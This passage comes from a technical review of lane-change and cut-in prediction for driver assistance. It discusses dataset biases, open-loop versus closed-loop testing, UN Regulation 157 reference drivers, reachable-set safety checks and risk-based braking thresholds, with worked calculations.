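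Even the 78% may partly depend on a cue that works only in highD. The model still scored above 71% at 7 to 8 seconds before the drift, typically 11 or more seconds before the crossing. Fast cars leave highD's short field of view too soon to provide samples that early, so these lane-change samples must come mostly from slow vehicles or from crossings near the far end. Unless the lane-keeping samples have the same mix of speeds, the model could learn that slow vehicles are more likely to change lanes, only because the drone filmed them for longer. Splitting the data by recording, as Manzour and colleagues did, doesn't remove this cue, because every recording has the same short field of view. Testing the model unchanged on exiD would be a good way to check whether it relies on this cue.

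### Near-crashes

A lane-change forecast matters most when a car cuts in with too little room, and ordinary recordings contain few such moments. *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (2026) searched highD for emergency lane changes lasting under 2 seconds and found 520, about 5% of the more than 11,000 in the dataset. Even this count overstates the number of dangerous cut-ins. The fastest cars in Li and colleagues' German data took almost 4 seconds for the full movement, so the 2 seconds probably cover only part of it, and a quick move into an empty lane isn't dangerous.

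The margin of error depends on the size of the test set. If a network catches 90% of 520 emergency lane changes, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way. With 50 real near-crashes, it would be about 8 points, too wide to tell a network that misses one in twenty from one that misses one in seven.

One remedy is to add recordings of dangerous driving. Manzour's group developed the predictor in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) for near-crash scenarios and trained it on highD and a dataset called CRASH. Five of its 12 inputs are times to collision with surrounding vehicles. Near-crash cases also need their own score, because an average over all samples would hide how well the predictor handles them.

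*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) trained a path-prediction network on lane changes that drivers made after coming upon a crash, then tested it on other expressways, one of them in another city. At the first new site, the network's error rose by 2% to 8%. The strongest rival design's error rose by up to 14%, from an average of 0.80 to 0.92 metres over five seconds. These increases are modest, but the drivers were avoiding a crash that had already happened, and data from the seconds before a collision, when a forecast could still prevent it, remain the rarest.

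## Testing the predictor inside the driving loop

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from open-loop tests, where the predictions don't affect how the car drives. In a closed-loop test, the predictions control the car's steering or braking, as they did when SwapTransformer drove laps in Volkswagen's simulator. Predictors with small errors on recordings don't always drive better than crude ones, and some drive much worse.

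### Drifting away from the training data

A network that learns by imitation trains on the situations the recorded driver got into. Suppose such a network controls the distance to a truck ahead, and its speed commands are 0.5 m/s too high. After ten seconds the gap is 5 metres shorter than the recorded driver would have left. The training data may contain no gap that short, so the next commands are likely to be worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this as a compounding of errors. An open-loop test can't detect it because it returns the network to the recorded situation at every step.

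*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a worst-case estimate of how much a network's mistakes can compound when it drives. Suppose a drive has H steps, each bad step loses one point, and the network chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step. On recordings, it makes ε × H wrong choices on average. When it drives, it can lose up to about ε × H² more points than the expert, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. If ε is 0.1% and the drive has 100 steps, the network averages 0.1 wrong choices on recordings but up to about 10 bad steps on the road.

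The worst case assumes that the car never recovers after drifting off course. Travel Assist steers the car back to the middle of its lane whatever the network commands, so the car has less room to drift when the network chooses only lane changes and speeds than when it controls the steering wheel.

The 2010 paper's remedy, DAgger, is to let the network drive, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the network reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. It beat earlier methods on two video games, one of them a racing game. The 2020 paper proves that no method can avoid the squared growth in the worst case, even if it can consult an expert. Volkswagen's data would suit DAgger because the labels come from a program that can label any situation the simulator produces. The team wants to use human drivers later, who would have to judge situations they had not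 driven into themselves.

### Copying the present speed

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme form of speed copying called the "inertia problem". In recorded driving, a car stopped at a red light nearly always stays stopped in the next moment. The network learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too often and has trouble moving off again.

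Engineers can't simply remove the speed from the input, because the network needs it to choose between accelerating and braking. Codevilla and colleagues instead added a second output that predicts the car's speed from the camera image. This prediction requires the shared layers to detect visual cues such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, which the driving output can then use too. SwapTransformer also has a speed output, but its input already contains the last five seconds of the car's speed, so its speed loss doesn't train the network to use traffic cues to the same extent.

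Copying can also distort comparisons between methods. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on nuScenes, a widely used collection of city recordings. A simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic, matched the best open-loop scores there.

### Other drivers respond to the car

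Forecasts of other vehicles are also hard to test on recordings, because the recorded vehicles can't react to the assisted car. For example, if the assisted car brakes for an expected cut-in, it opens a gap that the other driver may take, but if it keeps its speed, that driver may stay behind the truck ahead. The recording contains only one of these outcomes.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares prediction error with driving performance in a simulator of dense city traffic whose road users react to the car. Eight predictors each guided the car through 50 scenarios, with two different planners. The driving score combined the distance kept from others, the average speed and the smoothness of the ride. Prediction error on previously recorded scenes had no significant correlation with this score. With one planner, the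 predictors with larger errors even seemed to drive better. When the team measured the error during the drive itself, with other road users reacting, the correlation became strong. The team attributes 77% of the original mismatch with the simpler planner, and 70% with the more advanced one, to the missing reactions in the recorded scenes.

Computing time also mattered. The team ran the simulator in real time and then slowed it down, which gave the advanced planner more time to compute. The table shows driving scores for five of the predictors.

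| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest rules beat every other predictor because the slower ones left the planner too little time to finish its search. With thirty times as long, the LSTM overtook constant velocity, but four of the five predictors were then within 0.03 of each other, and 50 scenarios are hardly enough to tell them apart. The decision trees of Kılınç and colleagues show that learned predictors can be fast, but DSiGAT's computing time would be a serious handicap.

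### How far open-loop scores can be trusted

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. They compared each network's mean squared error on recordings with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the networks, the two measures had an absolute correlation of only 0.39.

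The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included moments in which the team had disturbed the steering and the expert had to recover. It reached 0.77 with views from two extra cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right. Both changes test the network away from the expert's usual path, where a drifting car ends up.

The choice of error measure also mattered. Mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 on the original recordings. Networks trained on it drove better than those trained on squared error. In the training town they completed 96% of trips, compared with 84%, and in a new town they completed 52%, compared with 20%. In the training town, the network that drove better had the larger squared error.

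Codevilla and colleagues then compared two networks with similar average errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A short, large error at a bend barely changes an average over hours of driving, and the same would be true of a missed cut-in.

Wang and colleagues compared published scores of newer networks that plan a car's whole path. Across seven of them, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with the driving score in CARLA. One of the seven, UniAD, had the smallest distance error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests, modelled on the Euro NCAP crash tests, in which UniAD collided in 89% of runs.

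An open-loop score can better predict how well a car drives if it measures more than distance. For eight networks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between driving performance in CARLA and a score that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45, because all eight networks avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of the recorded cases and so barely differed on that measure. The results came from different papers, and adding a few more networks could change the correlations noticeably. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader score for forecasts of other vehicles. It combines accuracy with how many plausible futures the predictor covers, weighted by how critical the scene is, and it tracked the car's driving performance more closely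 than error alone.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of open-loop scores. It reports that when one design was trained at several sizes, the improvements on recordings carried over to closed-loop driving. It also notes that the studies with the opposite result compared different models. An engineer can therefore use recordings to choose a network's size with some confidence, but needs a closed-loop test to choose between designs.

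### A risky merge, with and without prediction

*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, from Manzour's group, directly tests a lane-change forecast in CARLA. A target vehicle in the right-hand lane closes in on a slower one and moves left into the path of the assisted car. The team compared an assisted car that reacts, one that uses the forecast to brake early, and one that uses it to change lanes itself.

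Once the predictor forecasts a lane change, the software treats the target vehicle as if it were already in its new lane. It then calculates the risk in each lane as the sum of 1 / (time to collision) over the vehicles there. A lane with one vehicle 4 seconds from collision has a risk of 0.25, and a lane with two vehicles, 5 and 10 seconds away, has a risk of 0.3. The car takes the available lane with the lowest risk. If it stays in its lane, a standard car-following formula sets its acceleration. The reactive car uses the same formula but does not respond to the target vehicle until that vehicle has entered the lane.

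The predictor recognised the lane change about 2.5 seconds before the crossing. The team gives 3 to 4 seconds as the usual figure, but that comes from other scenarios. The motion figures in the table, except for the smallest time to collision, cover the three seconds before the reactive car crashed.

| | Reactive | Early braking | Early lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes on the road | 2 | 2 | 3 |
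| Response before the moment of the crash | 0.97 s | about 3.5 s | about 3.5 s |
| Collision | yes | no | no |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.015 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Peak deceleration | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Typical jerk (change of acceleration) | 4.7 m/s³ | 1.9 m/s³ | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Typical sideways acceleration | 0.04 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Vibration, weighted for human sensitivity | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

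The forecast gave the car about 2.5 seconds more to respond. Even if the reactive car had braked at its peak deceleration for the whole 0.97 seconds before the impact, it would have slowed by only about 6 m/s. Early braking lowered the peak deceleration by 31.5% to 4.4 m/s², which is still hard braking, and the weighted vibration hardly changed. Both braking cars fall into the range that the comfort standard ISO 2631-1 labels "uncomfortable" to "very uncomfortable". The early lane change was far smoother. Its time to collision was only 1.3 seconds, but that measure ignores the sideways distance between the two vehicles.

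These results are much weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The team ran each setup three times and took all the numbers from one representative run. Even three runs without a collision would be weak evidence, because a car that crashes 63% of the time has three clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. The early lane change also needed a third lane, which the other two cars didn't have, so its advantage comes partly from a wider road.

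The reactive car is also a weak baseline. Most of the 2.5 seconds comes from its rule of ignoring a vehicle until that vehicle is in its lane. A simple rule that responds to sideways drift might have recovered a second or more, but the team didn't test one. The team also didn't include target vehicles that stay in their lane, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the predictor would have made the car brake unnecessarily.

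### A truck that uses the simpler forecast

In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting traffic for a truck simulated in SUMO on a three-lane motorway, and kept the simpler one. Five times a second, the truck's planner compares possible accelerations and lane changes up to a second ahead, which requires predicting where the surrounding vehicles will be.

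The first method, reactive prediction, uses a copy of SUMO's own car-following rules, rather than a learned model, to adjust each vehicle's speed to the one in front. The second assumes that every vehicle keeps its present acceleration. The team compared both with the positions that SUMO then produced in 100 simulated drives. One second ahead, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.22 to 0.44 metres for the reactive method, depending on where the vehicle was relative to the truck, and 0.09 to 0.13 metres for constant acceleration.

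The reactive method did worse even though the simulated drivers follow nearly the same rules. Its main weakness is at the edge of the truck's sensor range, 150 metres away. The truck detects nothing ahead of the front vehicle in each lane, so the rules treat that vehicle's road as clear and predict that it will speed up. They then predict that the vehicle behind will speed up too, and the error spreads back along the lane towards the truck. When the team held the front vehicle at a constant speed, the errors shrank but didn't disappear, because small inaccuracies in each vehicle's prediction still affected the next. The constant-acceleration forecast treats every vehicle separately, so errors can't spread between them.

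The short forecast horizon explains the rest. If a driver starts braking at 2 m/s² just after the forecast, a method that assumes a steady speed is wrong by 1 metre after one second, about 6 metres after 2.5 seconds and 25 metres after five. Over one second, the planner needs little more than the current acceleration, but a cut-in forecast has to cover a longer period. The truck's forecast also assumes that every vehicle stays in its lane. If a vehicle is already changing lanes, the planner counts it in both, a sensible precaution that gives no warning before the move starts. Hamze and colleagues list this as a limitation.

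A learned network does help this truck when it estimates the cost of everything that happens after the planned steps. With this network and three planned steps (0.6 seconds), the average cost was 329, compared with 754 for five planned steps without it. The truck had no collisions in 100 episodes either way. The costs vary so much between episodes that this difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Looking further ahead with fixed car-following rules did not replace the network. When the team extended the plan by 20 simulated steps instead of 10, collisions became more frequent at every planning length.

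### Merging into dense traffic

In *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning*, Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues tested a transformer that forecasts up to five seconds ahead. It needs only 0.4 seconds of observation, so it can start predicting soon after a vehicle comes into view. Many earlier networks need two seconds or more. On the exiD dataset, its typical position error after five seconds was 1.75 metres, against 2.82 metres for a forecast that assumes constant velocity.

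On the straight motorways of highD, the learned forecast also had a lower error at five seconds (1.15 metres against 1.76), but a slightly higher one at one second (0.12 against 0.10). On exiD, its error was lower even at one second (0.17 against 0.25).

The Warwick team then planned the paths of 97 vehicles merging from a slip road in one exiD recording. A planner based on model predictive control received the constant-velocity forecast, the learned forecast, or the vehicles' true future positions. The table gives results for traffic within 50 metres of the planned path and for traffic within 3 metres. The risk measure is one divided by the time to collision, so lower is safer.

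| Measure | Traffic | Constant velocity | Learned | True future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk (1/s) | within 50 m | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.185 |
| | within 3 m | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | within 50 m | 4.87 | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| | within 3 m | 5.61 | 4.50 | 4.32 |
| Driving and braking force (kN) | within 50 m | 9.13 | 8.99 | 8.97 |
| | within 3 m | 12.65 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

Overall, the learned forecast lowered the risk measure by 9% and barely changed the comfort or the force. With traffic within 3 metres, it lowered the risk by 19%, the jerk by 20% and the force by 13%. An extra metre of accuracy matters much more when the gap is 3 metres than when it is 30. On every measure, the planner did almost as well with the learned forecast as with the true future, so a more accurate network could hardly have improved it.

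The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and never reacted to the merging car, so the test leaves out the interaction between drivers that makes merging difficult. All 97 merges come from one site, and the study reports no collision counts. The constant-velocity baseline is also weaker than the constant-acceleration model that the truck uses.

### An LSTM for cruise control

Singh, Mozaffari and colleagues (2023), in *LSTM-based Preceding Vehicle Behaviour Prediction during Aggressive Lane Change for ACC Application*, apply an LSTM to adaptive cruise control after a cut-in. The network takes the positions and speeds of both vehicles and the distance to the point of the lane change, and outputs an acceleration command for the car behind. Despite the title, it doesn't forecast the behaviour of the vehicle that cuts in.

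The training data came from 259 aggressive lane changes in highD. The team reports an accuracy of 98.5% for the LSTM, 92.6% for a controller based on model predictive control and 79.25% for a plain neural network, but doesn't define accuracy for a quantity like acceleration. The comparison also favours the LSTM, because it was trained to copy the recorded drivers, while the controller optimises a different objective and scores lower whenever its output differs from what the drivers did. The study gives no results for gaps, braking or collisions.

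The published examples don't test cruise control very hard either. In all seven, the vehicle ahead is 3 to 8 m/s faster than the car behind, which is speeding up very slightly, so the driver behind has no need to brake. The study therefore provides no evidence that learned prediction makes cruise control safer.

### When learned prediction has helped

How much a good forecast improves driving depends on the planner that uses it. *Closing the Loop* tested this with 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. One planner used only each vehicle's most probable future. The other planned for several futures at once, with the same first moves for all of them, so it could wait to see which one happened. The table shows the nuPlan driving score, where 1 is best, and the percentage of scenes with a collision, where each scene counts for 2%.

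| Forecast | One future: score | One future: collisions | Several futures: score | Several futures: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR-Mini, learned | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer, learned | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| AutoBot, learned | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple motion rules | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

With the first planner, the simple rules scored as well as the best learned network, and there were collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes even with perfect forecasts. With the second, every learned network scored higher than the simple rules. MTR-Mini scored highest, although it has 86% fewer weights than the full version and was less accurate on recordings. The collision rates are too coarse to rank the networks, because most differences are only one or two scenes.

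Learned forecasts have improved driving when they covered several seconds, when other vehicles were close, and when the planner could use more than one possible future. They also have to arrive in time for the planner. Over about a second, a simple rule can be enough. Constant acceleration worked well for the truck's planner, and constant velocity slightly beat the learned forecast on highD, though not on exiD. All the driving tests were simulations, and in two of the studies with positive results the other vehicles could not react.

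There is even less evidence on lane-change forecasts, because the merging and nuPlan studies tested forecasts of whole paths. The CARLA merge is the only test here where a predicted lane-change class changed what the car did. A convincing follow-up would need hundreds of varied scenes, a comparison with a drift-based rule, and many cases where the target vehicle approaches a slower one and then stays behind it. In those cases, braking early is a mistake that the car behind the assisted car has to react to.

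## Limiting the harm of a wrong or late prediction

Every predictor makes mistakes, so engineers must also decide what the assisted car does when a prediction is wrong or late. The best response depends on the kind of error, because a missed cut-in mainly endangers the people in front, while a false alarm endangers the people behind.

### Six errors and their physical results

The examples in the table are calculations. Unless a row gives other speeds, the assisted car travels at 120 km/h and the other car is 20 metres ahead, travelling at 90 km/h.

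| Error | What happens on the road | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cut-in | The assisted car keeps its speed until another function or the driver reacts | Contact after 2.4 s |
| Late cut-in | The car brakes, but has to brake harder | A two-second delay raises the braking needed from 1.7 to 10.4 m/s² |
| False alarm | The car brakes for nothing, and the driver behind has to respond | At 3 m/s², the gap behind shrinks by 3.4 m if that driver takes 1.5 s to react |
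| Wrong direction | The car treats a vehicle moving into its lane as one moving away | Same as a missed cut-in, or worse if the assisted car speeds up |
| Wrong speed | The planned braking is too weak or too strong | Overestimating the other car's speed by 2 m/s lowers the planned braking from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s² |
| Unsafe lane change by the assisted car | A car approaching from behind has to brake | A car 30 m behind and 40 km/h faster needs 4.3 m/s² after a 1.4 s reaction |

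Unsafe lane changes are the easiest mistake to prevent, because staying in the lane is nearly always safe. When another vehicle might cut in, there is no similarly safe default, since both braking and not braking can be wrong.

### A cut-in at 20 metres

The assisted car at 120 km/h is 8.3 m/s faster than the car entering at 90 km/h. To match its speed without touching it, the assisted car needs a deceleration of

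(speed difference)² / (2 × gap)

The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres for every second without braking.

| Start of braking | Gap | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s before the car enters | 36.7 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 1 s before | 28.3 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| As it enters | 20.0 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 1 s after | 11.7 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 2 s after | 3.3 m | 10.4 m/s² |

The last figure is more than most cars can achieve, even on a dry road. The first second of delay adds 1.3 m/s² to the required braking and the next adds 7.4 m/s², so a predictor that is usually half a second late can leave enough time to brake in one cut-in but not in another.

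These are minimum values because they assume that the brakes work instantly and that the other car keeps its speed, and they leave no gap between the two cars. To keep 10 metres between them, the assisted car would need to brake at 3.5 m/s² if it started as the other car entered, or at 1.9 m/s² if it started a second earlier.

Drivers often change lanes into gaps smaller than 20 metres. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,000 lane changes in which drivers accepted a median gap of about 8 metres. The accepted gap depended strongly on the speed difference, so most of those lane changes were probably much less dangerous than one into an 8-metre gap at a speed difference of 30 km/h. The paper also cites evidence that near-crashes cluster at times to collision below 2 seconds.

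### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car themselves at up to 130 km/h. It doesn't apply to driver assistance, but it describes in numbers how a "competent and careful" human driver handles a cut-in. It includes two driver models that authorities can use to judge whether a human could have prevented a collision. The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2, but the table names them by how they brake.

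| | Fixed-delay model (1) | Graded model (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the two cars' current speeds would bring them together |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Condition for braking | time to collision below 2 s | a risk score above zero |
| Deceleration | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk, up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one |
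| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full braking | the same rate (12.65 m/s³) |

Suppose the car in the example moves sideways at a steady 0.5 m/s, the lanes are 3.75 metres wide and the cars are 2 metres wide and 4 metres long. The fixed-delay model's 1.15-second delay ends soon after the car's side reaches the marking. The time to collision is still above 2 seconds then, so the model starts braking only 0.4 seconds after the car enters the lane, when the gap is 16.7 metres. It then brakes hard, and the gap never falls below about 10 metres.

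The graded model reacts as soon as the drift begins. It starts braking at 4 m/s² one second before the car reaches the marking, when 1.2 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. It would brake just as hard if the other driver drifted at that speed for a moment and then corrected.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-in near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each driver's braking from the recording, let a model drive instead, and kept the other car on its recorded path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

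The fixed-delay model did not brake in four events, none of which became a crash. In the other 34, it started braking a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human driver, and it crashed in three. In all three, the other car was moving sideways fast, which a model with a fixed delay can't adjust to. The graded model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human drivers and never crashed. But in five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. In earlier tests on highD, it often braked for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

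Two thirds of the drivers in these events were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove more like average or below-average drivers than careful ones. Matching the fixed-delay model is therefore a low bar for a cut-in predictor. Matching the graded model's early braking is enough only if the predictor also raises fewer false alarms.

The regulation's own requirement for cut-ins is stricter than the fixed-delay model suggests. The system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps a steady speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision exceeds

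speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when its front wheel is 0.3 metres past the marking. In the example this is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The formula amounts to braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds.

### Simple rules outside the network

An independent safety check is a rule or calculation outside the learned model that can block or override its output. Travel Assist's check before a lane change is one example. Such a check is only partly independent if it uses the same sensor data as the model, because neither can react to a car that the sensors miss.

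**Time to collision and gap.** The simplest checks calculate the time to collision by dividing the gap by the speed difference. With a limit of 2 seconds, this check would respond to the 20-metre cut-in 0.4 seconds after the car enters. It fails when the speeds are equal, because two cars 5 metres apart, both at 120 km/h, have an infinite time to collision, so engineers add a minimum gap.

**Formal safe distances.** These rules assume that the car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The graded model in Regulation 157 uses the distance

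u × 0.75 s + u² / (2 × 6 m/s²) − w² / (2 × 7 m/s²)

where u is the speed of the assisted car and w that of the car in front. At 120 and 90 km/h, this gives 73 metres. With comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and 2 metres to spare at standstill, it gives 121 metres.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of rules of this type. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS turns the legal idea of a duty of care into minimum distances along and across the road. The distances depend on the vehicles' speeds, response times and braking limits.

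Drivers often break such rules. A car that cuts in 20 metres ahead, for example, leaves only about a quarter of the required 73 metres. A check that braked fully at every violation would therefore often brake hard in normal traffic. The graded model avoids this by limiting its braking to 4 m/s² until a collision is imminent.

**Assuming an undetected fast car.** If an automated system under Regulation 157 detects no car approaching from behind when it plans to change lanes, it must assume that there is one at the edge of its rear sensor range. It must also assume that this car is travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. At 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the system would need sensors that reach at least 58 metres back to change lanes. These assumptions apply even if a learned model estimates that a fast car is unlikely.

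### Reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every position that another car could reach in a given time, given limits on its braking, acceleration and steering. Suppose a neighbouring car can brake at up to 5 m/s², accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 1.5 m/s². Its possible positions span 4 metres along the road after one second and 16 metres after two. If it is alongside in a lane 3.75 metres wide, it could touch the assisted car after 1.5 seconds, so a planner that avoided the whole set would never overtake.

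A backward reachable set is less cautious because it accounts for the assisted car's own braking and steering. It contains only the situations in which the other driver could force a collision whatever the assisted car did.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) combined backward and forward reachable sets with a learned forecast in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*. They calculated the backward set in advance for more than five million combinations of relative position, heading and speed, so the car can look up the current situation in a few milliseconds. If the situation is outside the set, the check treats it as safe and stops.

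An LSTM trained on highD can predict another car's accelerations over the next two seconds if it keeps its lane, moves left or moves right. The program turns these into a probability for each possible position and adds up the probabilities of the positions that overlap the assisted car's planned path. If this total collision probability is above a threshold, such as 5%, the assisted car has to change its plan or warn the driver.

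The "confidence" in the title refers to how the method handles errors in its forecasts. It keeps five versions of each forecast, with the predicted spread multiplied by factors from one third to three, and gives more weight to the versions that best fit the accelerations it has just measured. The forecast therefore becomes less certain when the other car does something unexpected.

In simulations, a car cut in from 15 metres ahead while the assisted car travelled at 30 m/s. The car cutting in caused a crash at 25 m/s but only a near miss at 27 m/s.

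| Method | Collision probability 2.6 s before the crash | Highest probability in the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward set with fixed rules | 5% | over 40% |
| Forward set with learned forecast | 10% | 16% |
| The same with five confidence levels | 20% | 3% |

With a threshold of 5%, only the last method would have given no warning in the near miss. But the table covers only two events, and the team varied only the two starting speeds in its larger set of 256 simulated cut-ins.

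The method also has two theoretical weaknesses. Its guarantee depends on the assumed limits, and the study caps the other car's braking at 5 m/s², while Regulation 157 assumes up to 7 m/s². The method also calculates the total collision probability as if the five future time steps were independent. With a 5% chance of a collision at each step, the formula gives 23%, but the true chance would be 5% if the same path caused the collision at all five steps. The output is therefore closer to a risk score than to a calibrated probability.

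Calculating the forward set takes 30 to 50 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. Running that processor all the time could use a tenth of an electric car's power, so the quick look-up saves energy as well as time.

In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the forward set smaller by learning how each nearby driver behaves. The program draws an ellipse around the accelerations it has observed and assumes that the driver's future accelerations will stay inside it. The ellipse grows when a new acceleration falls outside. The planner calculates a normal path and a backup path together, and the backup has to avoid everything the other cars could reach, so the car's safety doesn't depend on an accurate forecast of what the other driver will do. The team tested the method in simulation and in real-world experiments.

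The guarantee holds only while drivers stay within their ellipses. A driver who has been calm for a minute and then swerves leaves the ellipse, and the program can detect this only once the swerve has begun. Including extreme accelerations from the start would cover the worst case, but because the ellipse never shrinks, the set would stay as large as the one Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

*Dual Stress* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the car still has a way out. It uses a by-product of model predictive control called a multiplier, which measures how strongly a safety limit is restricting the plan. In six pairs of simulated cut-ins, the other car moved identically, but the neighbouring lane was free in one case and blocked in the other. The alarm sounded in all six cases with a blocked lane and in none with a free lane. A time-to-collision rule would treat both cases in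 each pair alike. The alarm also sounded 2.35 seconds before the only collision in the road scenes. But a monitor that stays silent because the next lane is free is only useful if the car is able and allowed to swerve into it, and many driver-assistance systems brake but don't swerve.

### Weighting each manoeuvre by its probability

Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, developed a measure at Delft University of Technology that also accounts for how bad a crash would be. For each moment in the next three seconds, it adds up the following product over keeping the lane, moving left and moving right:

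probability of the manoeuvre × probability of a collision if it happens × severity

The risk is the highest of these sums. Severity is an energy in joules:

severity = ½ × M × (Mₒ / (M + Mₒ))² × (speed difference)²

M is the mass of the assisted car and Mₒ that of the other one. For two 1,500 kg cars, the severity is about 1,700 joules at a speed difference of 3 m/s and 13,000 joules at 8.3 m/s. The study's alarm threshold is 100 joules. If only one manoeuvre can lead to a collision, the alarm sounds when the combined probability reaches 6% at the smaller speed difference and 0.8% at the larger one. The alarm therefore sounds at a lower probability when the possible crash is more violent, without a separate threshold for each speed.

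The team tested it on 400 simulated cut-ins, of which 85 ended in a crash if nobody reacted.

| Measure | Alarm threshold | Crashes missed | Average warning before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3 s | 48 | 1.31 s |
| Older risk measure, without learned prediction | 50 J | 0 | 2.49 s |
| Delft measure | 100 J | 0 | 3.43 s |

The learned prediction added nearly a second of warning to the older measure. In the 20-metre example, an extra second lets the car brake at 1.7 m/s² instead of 3.0 m/s².

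Time to collision did badly mainly because the study calculated it only when both cars were in the same lane. A rule that included vehicles drifting towards the marking would have done better. The team also tuned the thresholds for the best accuracy, apparently on the same 400 cases, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The other car cut in in every case, so the test doesn't show how often the measure would trigger a warning for a car that stays in its lane. The manoeuvre predictions were also less reliable in simulation: they were right 88% of the time in the one cut-in that the team analysed in detail, compared with about 95% on highD.

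### Choosing the alarm threshold

The cost-based decision rule described earlier also gives a threshold for braking. Let p be the probability of a cut-in, A the harm that braking prevents if the car does cut in, and B the harm that braking causes if it doesn't. Braking is worthwhile when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (A + B)

Each response prevents and causes different amounts of harm, so each needs its own probability threshold. Suppose, in invented units, that easing off the accelerator prevents 50 units of harm in a real cut-in and causes 1 unit in a false alarm. The car should ease off when the probability of a cut-in exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If hard braking prevents a further 50 units but causes 20 in a false alarm, its threshold is 20/70, or about 29%. Between 2% and 29%, the car should only ease off, which also gives the prediction time to become more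 certain.

The thresholds should also change with the gap. At 36.7 metres, waiting another second raises the braking needed only from 0.9 to 1.2 m/s², so waiting does little harm. At 11.7 metres, the same wait raises it from 3.0 to 10.4 m/s², so the car should act on a much lower probability.

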